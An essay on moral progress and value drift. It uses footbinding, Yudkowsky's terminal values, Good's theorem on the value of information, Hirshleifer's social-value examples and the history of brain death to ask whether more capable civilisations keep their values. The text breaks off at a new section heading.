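# Technology, moral progress and value drift: whether a more capable civilisation will stay true to human values

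## What it means for values to change and for the world to improve

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether a civilisation that gains knowledge and technical power also becomes a better one. Some think better knowledge and tools let people achieve what they have always valued. Others think these developments change what people value, so that later generations may be content with a world their ancestors would have hated. The debate is part of ethics and draws on history, psychology and the study of cultural evolution. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) report in their survey of the field, *Moral progress*, that for much of the twentieth century scholars saw the loss of faith in moral progress as a form of progress, and that the subject revived in the 1980s and 1990s.

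Footbinding is a stock example of moral progress. Chinese families bound young girls' feet so tightly that the bones could not grow normally. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, observes that the custom lasted a thousand years and ended in a single generation. Parents may have learned something they had not known, or they may have come to want something else for their daughters.

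The best survey evidence on why footbinding ended in China comes from *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018), which concludes that the custom ended, district by district, as railways, roads and dredged rivers brought in factory thread and cloth that undersold girls' work. The paper analysed interviews with some 7,500 elderly women from twelve inland provinces, all born before 1943. About 57 per cent had had their feet bound at some time, typically from the age of five and nearly always by their mothers. Girls who spun, wove or made other goods for sale had around 1.6 times the odds of having bound feet, with county, birth year and family wealth held constant. Whether a girl had heard of the government's prohibition made no difference. The custom ended even though women still believed that binding brought a better marriage, which for most of them it did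 not.

This evidence has weaknesses. The link with paid handwork is firm in Sichuan, but in the survey of the other eleven provinces it narrowly fails a stricter statistical check. A girl's memory of a prohibition is an indirect measure of what her parents knew. Girls with bound feet spun no more per day than others, which weakens the claim that parents bound their daughters' feet to keep them spinning. Few of the women came from the coastal cities, where the custom ended earlier. Mackie argues instead that footbinding was a convention, which each family kept up because it expected other families to require bound feet in a bride. Such a custom can collapse quickly once families change their expectations together. The belief about marriage that outlived the practice counts somewhat against his explanation, though it was the women's own belief and not that of their prospective in-laws.

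On either account, parents may have wanted a living and a good match for their daughters all along. Alternatively, parents may have come to care more about a child's pain. Everyday language lacks the distinction needed to tell these explanations apart.

### Final values and instrumental beliefs

A final value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental belief is a belief about what brings those things about, and it can be true or false. Both differ from a practice, which is something a society does or permits, such as slavery or lending at interest.

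Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is his word for final). A man wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia, and he wants to save her life. The first want depends entirely on his belief about what penicillin does. If he thought the drug would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

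Yudkowsky puts this into the arithmetic of decision theory. Let the outcome "sister lives" have a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. Suppose the man believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives it. His final values are in U, and his instrumental beliefs are in P, along with any value he places on penicillin. If P changes, his wish to give penicillin changes too, even though U stays the same.

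People confuse wanting something for its own sake with wanting it as a means to something else, partly because they use the word "want" for both. The two also feel alike. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief to the person who holds them, although the first depends on a claim about what bans do. Even reducing crime is valuable because of its effects on things such as human lives and happiness. Yudkowsky thinks this confusion is why people who share values but disagree about facts so often see each other as monsters. He does not think this explains every moral dispute, and he gives female circumcision as an example of one that is not really about how best to reach a shared goal.

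The distinction is harder to draw in practice than in theory. Many people value democracy both for itself and because they think it checks corruption, and it would take some work to find out how much of their support would survive if they stopped believing that it does. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the split between instrumental and intrinsic value is incomplete, because values can also lie in the space of possibilities with which a person thinks. If so, a practice might end because people began to sort their options differently, with no obvious change in either U or P. Separating U from P is still the right place to start, since most of the dispute about progress is about which of the two has changed.

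### Three reasons a practice can change

People may give up a practice because their beliefs about how to achieve a goal have changed, even though the goal has not. Doctors always wanted their feverish patients to recover, and they stopped bleeding them when they learned that bleeding did not cure them.

People may also change what they do because their costs and options change, even though their values stay the same. In some Chinese markets, raw cotton came to sell for more than the thread a family could spin from it. Families there who stopped spinning still valued thread and money as they had before.

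Or final values may change. A town might give up cockfighting because its people have come to care that the birds suffer. They have always known about the suffering, birds cost no more than before, and no law forbids the fights.

Anyone who watches only what people do will have trouble saying which of these has happened. The penicillin case shows why. Suppose an observer sees that the man, who used to give the drug, now withholds it. Small changes to Yudkowsky's numbers produce that result by each of the three routes:

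| What changed | Worth of giving | Worth of withholding | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.3 | Gives it |
| Belief: he now thinks the drug saves one patient in ten | 0.1 | 0.3 | Withholds it |
| Cost: the drug now costs him something worth 0.7 on the same scale | 0.2 | 0.3 | Withholds it |
| Final value: he now wants his sister dead | 0.1 | 0.7 | Withholds it |

The last row describes a different man from the others, and nothing in his conduct at the bedside gives him away.

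Some economists use this freedom to hold tastes constant as a matter of method. They suggest that jackets with padded shoulders go out of fashion because people have a steady demand for social distinction, which last decade's jacket no longer meets. With enough unobserved goods and beliefs, a model of this kind can fit almost any behaviour. It is less convincing when something is known to change desires directly, as heroin does by acting on the brain. But a writer who says that people's values changed whenever a custom disappears has just as much freedom and just as little evidence.

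One test of whether values have changed is whether the old behaviour returns with the old conditions. Many of the women in the footbinding interviews had unbound their feet to avoid a fine or to flee the Japanese army, and many bound them again once the danger had passed. This looks like a response to circumstances rather than a change in values. The test is seldom possible for larger changes because the old conditions do not return. Factory thread, for example, stayed cheap. Even if the old conditions did return two generations later, people who had grown up without the custom might refuse to take it up. Their refusal would show that values differ now, but not that a change of values ended the custom.

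Another way to learn what people value is to ask them, and Yudkowsky recommends hypothetical questions of the form "would you do X if Y?" He adds that people do not know their own values well and make many errors when they reconstruct them.

### Moral progress, value drift and random drift

Writers disagree about how much the term "moral progress" should cover. Sauer and colleagues describe a broad conception that counts any morally desirable change, from a father learning patience to a worldwide fall in murder. The narrow conception counts only some of these changes. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, for instance, count a change only if it comes about through the exercise or improvement of people's moral powers, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. A tyrant's death from cancer may be desirable, but it doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does much of the decline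 of violence in Europe since about 1450, which they attribute mainly to states becoming better at keeping the peace. Other writers restrict the term to institutions and practices, or to particular societies and times.

Whether the end of footbinding was moral progress in this sense depends on what caused it. If Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips are right about the thread, the textile market spared the girls of inland China from footbinding, and Buchanan and Powell would have to call that an improvement without moral progress. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examined the arguments that moral progress often happens because many people reason their way to better moral beliefs, and found that the available evidence does not support the assumptions behind them. A definition of moral progress that requires a particular cause would therefore leave most of the famous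 examples in doubt.

From here on, "moral progress" means a change in moral beliefs or practices that is an improvement by a stated standard, whatever caused it. The standard has to be stated because there are several candidates, such as total happiness, the reach of moral concern, or a list of human capabilities. A fixed standard is a single set of values used to judge every period, whatever people valued at the time.

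"Value drift" is used even more loosely. Much of the discussion comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and then do it. A reference page on the movement's forum, *Value drift*, applies the term to any change in the values of an individual or a community, including changes for the better. A forum post, *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither*, describes both this broad use and a much narrower one, in which drift means losing motivation to do altruistic things. Dakara, in *Value Drift*, applies the term to AI systems as well as people and stresses that the change is often unintended.

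Each of these uses causes trouble here. If drift means any change of values, a society that reasons its way to a better morality has drifted, and we cannot ask whether it learned or drifted. If drift is by definition a loss, calling a change drift assumes it was bad before we have looked at the evidence. In this report, value drift therefore means a change in final values that has some cause other than learning facts or reasoning from the earlier values. Suppose a man believes that everyone's pain matters but has never thought about prisoners. If he realises that his principle covers them and begins to care about them for their own sake, he has not drifted. But a sociable woman has drifted if she reads in a letter that someone she loved has died and permanently loses her taste for company. She learned a fact, but it changed her as an illness might have, without giving her a reason to think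 company worthless.

Drift and progress can therefore go together. If only habit and mood led the town to give up cockfighting, its values drifted, but it also made progress by any standard that counts the suffering of birds. Things can also get worse without drift. When a ruler who has always wanted obedience learns a better way to find dissidents, his values have not drifted, but by most standards his country is worse off as a result.

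Random drift is value drift with no preferred direction. Suppose each generation copies its parents' values with a small error that is equally likely to go either way. The errors cancel on average, but the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. After a hundred generations, a society's values would typically have moved about ten times the size of one generation's error, in an unpredictable direction. People living then may well see the change as progress, because they judge it by the values they ended up with. Selection can also give drift a direction. Values spread or vanish as the people or groups that hold them grow or shrink, so selection steadily favours values that help their holders multiply.

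### Persons, generations and civilisations

"Our" in "our values changed" can refer to different things. Within a person, values change through ageing, grief, drugs, company and reflection, but here too a change in conduct doesn't always mean a change in values. A forum post, *The community's conception of value drifting is sometimes too narrow*, cites Toon Alfrink's argument that most people who leave effective altruism do so because their incentives have changed, not their values.

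Values can change between generations without anyone changing their mind, because children may not adopt everything their parents cared about. In the survey of eleven provinces, a girl whose mother had bound feet had about six times the odds of having bound feet herself. Mothers seem to have passed on a belief in the custom, but binding was also a skill, and some women said they had escaped it because their mother had died or remarried and was not there to do it. In such families the custom could lapse in one generation without anyone deciding against it.

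A civilisation's values can change even if every family passes on its own values perfectly. Suppose two communities of equal size hold opposite values, and one doubles in each generation while the other stays the same size. After three generations, the growing community makes up eight ninths of the population, so most people now hold its values, although nobody has changed their own. Evidence about one level is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a finding that adults rarely change their deepest values is little help in predicting what their civilisation will value in five hundred years.

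### The main positions

Optimists about knowledge hold that bad practices come largely from scarcity and false beliefs about how to achieve goals, so better science and tools will improve the world as judged by values people already have. Researchers who study techno-moral change, which is change in moral beliefs and practices partly caused by technology, reply that new tools also change what people value, and that a later age may meet its own standards but fail ours. The economist Robin Hanson fears cultural drift and warns on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. A counterargument is that selection will eventually favour people who care about the distant future, because they are the ones who plan for it. Defenders of idealised values would judge any age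 by what its people would value with full information and careful reflection, and many expect different societies to converge under those conditions. Some cultural relativists deny that one age can be better or worse than another by any standard outside particular cultures.

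## The case that better knowledge and tools improve the world by fixed values

The optimists' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many bad practices persist because people hold false instrumental beliefs, or because scarcity leaves them no better way to get what they need.
2. Science corrects false beliefs, and technology relieves scarcity.
3. People's final values stay the same while this happens.
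4. So, as science and technology advance, the world improves by the values people already have.

"Bad" here means bad by the values of the people who keep up the practice, so the argument doesn't depend on modern values being better than ancient ones. If a mother binds her daughter's feet to get her a good husband and fails to get her one, she has made a mistake by her own standard. But a practice that benefits the people who keep it up while harming others does not count as bad under this definition.

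The footbinding evidence somewhat supports the first premise. It also shows that science and technology need not work together, since cheap thread seems to have ended the custom while the false belief about marriage survived.

### Science as a cause of moral progress

Michael Shermer (2015), publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*, argues in *The influence of science and reason on moral progress* that science and reason have made people more tolerant and have widened "the moral sphere", the people a community treats as worthy of respect. He makes the same case at length in his book *The Moral Arc*. *A Protopian View of Moral Progress*, a review of the book, quotes his claim that secular rather than religious forces produced most of the moral development of recent centuries. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he uses witch trials as his model case, arguing that people stopped burning witches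 because they stopped believing in them, and that the old belief was more mistaken than immoral.

The witch trial fits the numbered argument very well, but other parts of Shermer's case fit it less well. He gives some of the credit to travel, trade and literacy, which bring people into contact with strangers and make them more empathetic. For example, people who know someone gay are more likely to support same-sex marriage. They may have dropped a false belief about gay people. But if knowing someone gay simply made them care about people they had not cared about before, their values have drifted. Premise 3 rules out that change, even though it may well be moral progress.

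In an interview with the World Science Festival, Shermer also credits the abstract reasoning that most modern jobs demand. He retells a story in which the intelligence researcher James Flynn asked his father whether he would be a lesser person if he woke up the next day with black skin. His father answered that nobody had ever heard of skin changing colour. Someone who takes the question seriously may find that his own principles already condemn the way he treats other people. The optimist can cite such a person as support because his values have not drifted.

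Shermer does not think progress is inevitable. He says in the interview that the world could go backwards, though he finds it unlikely and can't imagine any country legalising slavery again. He is more confident about ending scarcity, and predicts that by the end of this century everyone will be as prosperous as people in the developed world are now. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews complains that he dismisses resource shortages, environmental damage and political instability. If the reviewer is right, the problem is with premise 2, because people might keep their values and learn a great deal but still lack the means to live by them.

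The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), makes the wider claim that social change is biased in favour of moral improvement. Science plays some of the same role in his account as in Shermer's. New findings discredit beliefs about supposed differences between groups, and the prejudices that relied on those beliefs fade. But he also lists technological innovation, social movements and the growth of societies among the causes. He locates progress in institutions, which store moral gains and pass them on, rather than in individual minds. On his account, a society could improve a good deal without its members becoming wiser or kinder, though he does not guarantee that any society will improve.

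Sauer's book also contains one of the better supports for premise 3. He holds that there is strong evidence of moral agreement across cultures and periods. If people have always shared their basic values, then much of the apparent moral disagreement between us and our ancestors must come from different beliefs and circumstances. But two societies can share the same values and weigh them differently, and a change in the weights is a change in final values. If one society puts loyalty to kin above fairness to strangers and another does the reverse, they will run their courts and hire their officials differently, and learning more about the world might never bring them together.

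### Lending at interest, and bad values as mistakes

Some optimists go further than Shermer. In online discussions of rationality, they argue that most of what we call bad values comes from objective mistakes, either about the world or in moral reasoning, and not from some part of human nature that reasoning cannot change. If so, more reflection should correct the mistakes. One of their examples is lending at interest. Many of our ancestors condemned it, but the optimists think those ancestors would change their minds if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy.

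Suppose a weaver borrows 100 coins at 5 per cent and buys a loom that earns her an extra 20 coins a year. After paying the interest she is 15 coins a year better off, and the lender is 5 coins better off. A man who opposed lending because he thought it ruined borrowers now has a reason to drop his opposition, even though he cares about borrowers as much as he did before.

It isn't clear, though, that his ancestors were mistaken. A villager who borrows grain in a famine, and must repay it with 50% interest at the harvest, may well lose his land. If most loans were like that, the opponents of interest were right about the loans they knew, and what changed later was the economy. This still fits the optimist's argument, because relief from scarcity is half of premise 2. But if the opponents thought it wrong in itself to profit from a neighbour's need, then people who now lend without guilt have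 lost a value their ancestors had, which does not fit the argument.

One reply is that nobody ever cared about interest as such, and that people on both sides cared about something more general, such as common prosperity. This may be true of lending. But a value this vague, like the economists' steady demand for social distinction, can be found behind any change. If premise 3 allows such values, it can't be false and is uninformative. Optimists need to name the final values they mean before looking at the history, and then show that those values held steady while beliefs and circumstances changed.

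The claim that bad values are mistakes has a further problem. People hold some false beliefs because those beliefs win them standing in their group, and they avoid anyone who might change their minds. More scientific knowledge does not correct mistakes of this kind.

The other problem is that good values may rest on mistakes too. Suppose a master pays his servants fairly only because he fears hell. If there is no hell, he has a false instrumental belief, and reading a sceptical pamphlet might correct it. He would then pay his servants less, getting more of what he had always wanted but leaving them worse off. The optimist has to claim that errors have supported more cruelty than kindness. This is plausible for witch trials, but nobody has counted the cases on each side.

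### Good's theorem

Suppose the three premises are true. Better information then helps people get more of what they want on average, although true information sometimes leads them to do worse. The proof comes from decision theory, and philosophers usually credit it to a three-page note published in 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes several forerunners. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had left one in his unpublished notes.

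Good considered a single person with fixed utilities who can either choose now or make a free observation first. After observing, his new probability for each hypothesis is his old probability for it given what he has learned, and he chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Good proved that the expected utility of observing first, calculated before he observes, is never lower than that of choosing at once.

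Take a physician who must decide whether to bleed a feverish patient. He gives a probability of 0.7 to bleeding helping, which is worth +10, and 0.3 to its doing harm, which is worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. If he acts now he will bleed the patient, and the expected utility is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

Suppose a free test would tell him for certain which sort of patient he has. With probability 0.7 he will learn that bleeding helps, and he will bleed. With probability 0.3 he will learn that it harms, and he will refrain. Testing first is therefore worth

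0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The gain of 3 comes entirely from the three patients in ten whom he would otherwise have harmed.

A less reliable test is worth less. If the test is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever sort of patient the physician has, testing first is worth 5. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, testing first is worth 4, the same as not testing, because even after a bad result he would still think bleeding more likely to help than to harm and would go ahead. With these numbers, a test helps him only if it is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

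The general proof is short. Call the hypotheses H, the possible results of the observation E, and the utility of act A if H is true u(A, H). For each act and each result, let

g(E, A) = Σ P(H and E) × u(A, H)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. This is the amount that result E adds to the overall expected utility if the person responds to it with act A. The two options are then worth

choosing now = max over A of [Σ g(E, A)]

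looking first = Σ [max over A of g(E, A)]

where the sums run over the possible results. A person who chooses now has to use one act for every result. A person who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, and nothing stops him from picking the same act every time. So looking first can't be worth less. It is worth more whenever there is some chance of a result after which the act he would have chosen is no longer the best. In the physician's case, bleeding has g = 7 for the good result and −3 for the bad one, while refraining has 0 for both. Choosing now gives the larger of 7 − 3 and 0. Looking first gives 7 + 0.

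Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the result also holds for much looser kinds of learning, such as getting evidence that leaves a person uncertain, or just thinking without any new evidence from outside. It is enough that the person trusts the coming change in his beliefs, which means roughly that his current probability matches the average of the probabilities he expects to end up with. This helps the optimists' case, because much of the improvement they hope for from reason would come from reflection rather than experiment.

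The argument for better tools doesn't require a theorem. A new tool adds an act to those already available, so the best available act can't be worse than before. Suppose the physician with the perfect test also acquires a drug worth 9 to any patient. He will bleed the seven patients in ten whom bleeding helps and give the drug to the other three, which raises his expected utility from 7 to 9.7.

The observation has to be free, and it must not spoil what the person is trying to achieve. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. Knowing something can also be a loss in itself. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only if she does not know who the villain is, so she is right to refuse a free plot summary. According to what Wheeler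 calls Bayesian lore, such apparent exceptions involve a hidden loss from learning, and once we count that loss the problem is an ordinary trade-off. An optimist can likewise weigh lost illusions against the gains from knowing more.

Skyrms also points out that the theorem fails in a rival theory of choice, which counts an act as good if performing it would be good news. It fails in peculiar cases where a psychologist has predicted what the person will do, and these cases have little bearing on medicine or farming.

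### When one person's information is another's loss

Good's theorem is about a single person. In a society, what one person learns can change what other people are willing to do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* how information may then hurt everyone.

Hirshleifer begins with identical people. Each will have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to corn but cannot change what they plant. If someone announces which harvest is coming, prices change but nobody's consumption does, so the announcement is worthless to the community. But if one person learns it in secret, he can sell the claims he knows will be worthless and buy ones that will pay out. His expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, and his whole gain comes from his neighbours' losses.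 People would therefore spend real resources to learn something that does the community no good.

Early news leaves people worse off when they differ in what they own. For example, a hill farm might yield 150 sacks of corn in a wet year and a valley farm 50, with the yields reversed in a dry year and both kinds of year equally likely. The two farmers can insure each other by agreeing in advance to share, so that each gets 100 sacks whatever the weather. But if a forecaster is going to announce the weather before they can agree, the farmer who learns he will have 150 sacks will have no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 150 or 50 sacks. If they value corn on a logarithmic scale, as Hirshleifer's people do, this gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 87 sacks or so, and each would give up as many as 13 sacks to keep the forecaster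 quiet. Hirshleifer concludes more generally that risk-averse people in this position would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the truth before they had traded.

The optimist has good answers, two of them from Hirshleifer himself. First, people in the real world produce things. Farmers who know that the year will be wet can plant a crop that grows well in rain, and this gain may outweigh the loss of insurance. In the example, the forecast would have to raise both harvests by about 15 per cent to make up for that loss. Second, the forecast does no harm if the farmers sign their agreement before they hear it. Hirshleifer regards this as the more realistic case, because trading and discovery go on all the time. A government can also arrange this order on purpose. If a cheap test could tell every newborn's parents which diseases the child would get, private insurers would want to see the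 result, but people could take the test without fear if the state had already enrolled everyone in a common scheme.

These answers are sound, but they don't prove that more information helps a group. A theorem shows that free information never leaves one person worse off in expectation. For a group, the effect depends on how much more its members can produce with the information and on what agreements they have already made. New knowledge seems likely to help when it brings vaccines or better seed, and less likely to when its main use is to get ahead of other people.

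### Knowledge in the service of harmful or indifferent aims

Good's theorem also holds for someone who wants the patient dead. Suppose his utilities are the physician's with the signs reversed. Without a test, he expects bleeding to help the patient, which has a utility of −4 for him, so he leaves the patient alone. With a perfect test, he bleeds exactly the three patients in ten whom bleeding will harm. The test raises his expected utility by 3 and lowers the patients' by 3, whereas it would have raised theirs by 3 if the physician had used it.

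If a fraction p of the people who get the test are poisoners and the rest are physicians, its average worth to a patient is

3 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 3 × (1 − 2p)

The net effect is positive as long as fewer than half of the people with medical knowledge are poisoners and each poisoner does no more harm than each physician does good. If a new technique let one poisoner reach a thousand patients while a physician could still treat only one, it would do net harm unless poisoners made up less than about one in a thousand of those who had it. As tools become more powerful, a society can tolerate fewer people with bad aims.

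Optimists can say that few people want to harm others for the sake of it, and that much apparent malice depends on false beliefs about its targets. They can add that potential victims gain knowledge too, so a poisoner is more likely to be caught in a town that can identify poisons. These replies have some force against hostile aims but less against indifference, which is far more common. Hirshleifer uses Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, as an example of an invention that created openings for speculators, and he lists the value of slaves among the prices it could be expected to move. The gin was a great success by the values of the planters and of people who wanted cheap cloth, and the planters did not need to hate the people they enslaved in order to profit from it.

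So the conclusion that "the world improves by those values" is ambiguous. It may mean that each person gets more of what they value, which can't be true of everybody when one person's gain is another's loss. Or it may mean that the world improves by some standard that counts everyone. That requires people who gain new powers to already care about those they affect, or to face laws, prices or opponents that make them act as though they did. None of the numbered premises establishes that either condition holds.

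### True findings that mislead

True information can also leave a person worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which you think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. You would stay in, because going out is worth 7 on average. Then you learn that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go out, but it turns out to be windy. You get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had by staying in.

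The optimist can accept this, because Good's theorem already allows for such cases. If you could have found out in advance whether it was raining, you would have got 14 on a sunny day, 6 on a windy one and 8 on a rainy one. That averages 9.3, compared with 8 for always staying in. Similarly, in 14 cases out of 100 the physician's 80 per cent test wrongly stops him from bleeding a patient whom bleeding would have helped, but in 24 it rightly stops him from harming one.

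Another of Pettigrew's examples is more troubling. A pointer is at position 1, 2, 3 or 4 on a dial, with equal probability. You can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Either bet wins 4 if you are right and loses 6 if you are wrong, so you would turn both down. But you may first glance at the dial for free, and a glance shows only that the pointer is at its true position or one of the two next to it. (Position 4 is next to position 1.) If the pointer is at 1, you learn that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose 6. The same thing happens wherever the pointer is, so you are certain to lose even though the glance was free and everything you learned from it was true.

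This does not contradict Good's proof, which requires that exactly one of the possible findings be true in any situation. Here three of the four are true wherever the pointer is. The optimist can point out that more knowledge would solve the problem. A person who understood how her glances worked could tell exactly where the pointer was, because only a pointer at 1 produces the finding "4, 1 or 2". Similarly, a drug company that publishes only its successful trials will mislead readers who take each true report at face value, but readers who know about the selection can allow for it.

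How reassuring this is depends on how well people understand their sources. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that in realistic cases the possible findings never divide up the possibilities as neatly as the proof requires, because a person who learns something also comes to know that she has learned it. The theorem also concerns what a person expects given his own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the physician believes his test is right 80 per cent of the time, but it is right only 40 per cent of the time. He will follow it, and his patients will get an average of 1, when they would have got 4 without it. Replacing ignorance with reliable knowledge is usually safe, but a society that overrates a new science may do worse for a while than one without it.

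### The premise of unchanged values

Every calculation so far has used the same utilities to guide the choice and to measure how well it turned out. Good's proof depends on this. When *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rebuilds the proof, it explicitly assumes that the person's basic desires do not change between now and the later choice. Skyrms gives an extreme example of what can go wrong at that later point, a "compulsive loser" who learns from the experiment exactly as he should and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. Anyone who expected to become such a person would do better to choose now.

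Value drift is less dramatic, but it makes the proof fail at the same step. Let U be the values of people living now, and V the values of the later people who will use what science discovers. If V stays fixed from then on, free information will not lower their expected utility as measured by V, but it could either raise or lower expected utility as measured by U.

Suppose the physician trains a pupil and leaves him the perfect test. After years of practice, the pupil comes to love the ceremony of bleeding for its own sake, and it is worth 12 to him on the old scale. He still cares about his patients. But when the test shows that bleeding will harm someone, he weighs the patient's −10 against his own +12 and goes ahead. The average for patients falls back to 4, the same as without the test. The pupil has made no error of fact or logic, and more tests would not help, because he would bleed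 every patient whatever they showed.

The optimist doesn't need values to stay exactly the same, because small changes may do no damage. If the ceremony were worth only 8 to the pupil, he would still spare the patients who would be harmed, and the full benefit of the test would survive. But the less reliable the knowledge, the smaller the changes must be to do no damage. With the 80 per cent test, a bad result makes the expected harm of bleeding only about 2.6, so a pupil to whom the ceremony was worth 3 would ignore it.

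One could also reply that the pupil's new taste would not survive full information and careful reflection. That may be right, but the reply then replaces people's actual values with idealised ones, and it gives no reason to expect that the pupil will ever do the reflecting.

Support for premise 3 has to come from history and psychology, because the theorem holds whether or not anyone's values are stable. Sauer's evidence of agreement across cultures provides such support, but Shermer's remarks on travel, trade and literacy count against the premise. Trade and printing relieved scarcity and spread knowledge, as premise 2 requires. If they also changed whom people cared about, they made premise 3 false.

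## The case that technology changes the values themselves

If trade and printing changed whom people cared about, they did more than help people get what they already wanted. Some philosophers of technology think technology often changes values in this way. They study techno-moral change and hold that technology and morality shape each other.

Tsjalling Swierstra and his co-authors think most morality is routine, and that people follow it without noticing until a new technology unsettles it. People then argue about things they used to take for granted, and may or may not settle into a new routine. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, reply that this does not explain why some changes pass quietly and others cause turmoil. They add a stage of moral uncertainty, in which people meet a situation their existing concepts do not cover, find this distressing,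 and look together for values and concepts that fit.

Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a tool changes what its user perceives and decides, and so helps produce the user's moral choices. He gives technology "an active, though not a final, role in morality".

Morality influences technology too. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes how activists such as Margaret Sanger, who wanted women to be able to have sex without risking pregnancy, helped fund the research that produced the contraceptive pill. Women who grew up with the pill later judged its effects by values it may have helped to form.

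If every generation's values depend partly on its tools, no generation can judge technology by values that technology has not influenced. We could still judge the year 2000 by a fixed standard, such as the values people held in 1900, but that standard would not be neutral, because the people of 1900 had grown up with their own tools.

### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways in which technology changes morality. They do not claim that the list is complete or that any mechanism matters more than the others. They take a change in morality to mean a change in what people think is good or right, or in how they act on it, which is much broader than a change in final values.

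The most obvious way technology can change values is by giving people new options. A mechanical ventilator, for example, lets doctors keep a body's organs working after the brain has stopped, so they have to decide whether they should.

Technology also changes the consequences people face for their decisions. Someone who insults a neighbour to his face risks retaliation. Commenting anonymously online carries much less risk, and people are often ruder when they do it, though they may value politeness as much as before.

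Transport and communications let people form new relationships. A gay teenager in a conservative village can move to a city with a large gay community. People who deal with distant strangers also have to work out what they owe them, and often extend to them the rules they had applied only to neighbours.

Technology changes what people in existing relationships expect of one another. The economist Jeremy Greenwood argues that washing machines and prepared meals freed women to consider careers, and that others then came to expect them to have careers. Sceptics reply that families came to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Danaher and Sætra do not take sides, because expectations changed in both accounts.

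Technology can shift power from one person to another. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers, who used to lie to customers in the showroom and invent reasons to buy that day. Salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, though they may not have valued honesty any more than before.

The remaining mechanism is a change in perception. Verbeek's example is the ultrasound scan, which measures features such as the fold at the back of a foetus's neck. Parents come to see the foetus as a possible patient and themselves as having a decision to make. The effect depends on what the parents already believed. A striking image may strengthen one person's conviction that the foetus is a child who deserves protection, and may lead another to see a disease that could be prevented.

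### The ventilator and brain death

In the early 1950s, doctors began to use mechanical ventilators, which pump air into the lungs and can keep the heart beating. Some patients on ventilators were in deep comas, and the electroencephalograph (EEG) detected no electrical activity in their brains. They were still alive by the traditional sign, a beating heart.

Nickel and colleagues trace the confusion that followed. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom doctors "had no language". Two years later, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he answered that it was up to doctors to define death. One American newspaper took this to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and another that they could withdraw artificial means.

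Transplant surgery made the question more pressing. Surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and a heart in 1967, and the accepted rule allowed them to take organs from a dying patient only after death. Surgeons at a 1966 symposium could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against redefining it just to obtain organs.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for brain death. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, was mainly concerned with how to treat patients who would never wake. The members debated whether they were defining irreversible coma, brain death or death itself. Some members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplants, though the committee took care not to present this as its motive. Doctors soon accepted the criteria, but critics complained that the committee had thought too much about the supply of organs and too little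 about what death is.

The rule that donors must be dead stayed in place, but the definition of death changed. The EEG gave doctors new facts to which they could apply the old rule, but no EEG reading could settle whether a person with a beating heart was dead. Doctors had to decide which feature of death mattered. Perhaps they asked what people had always feared about death and concluded that it was the permanent loss of consciousness. If so, they reasoned from earlier values, and those values did not drift. But if the definition changed because of the demand for organs, a rule that once protected every patient with a heartbeat came to protect fewer of them, with no change in its wording. The history gives some support to both interpretations, since members of the same committee had different concerns.

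Comparing people's stated principles before and after would not have revealed this change in values. The fact that people thought hard about the problem also gives only limited support to the optimist's case. On Nickel and colleagues' account, moral inquiry succeeds when it relieves the uncertainty and the group accepts the result. But a group could feel relieved because its answer was faithful to what it had always valued, or because the answer was convenient.

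### Duelling pistols and meat substitutes

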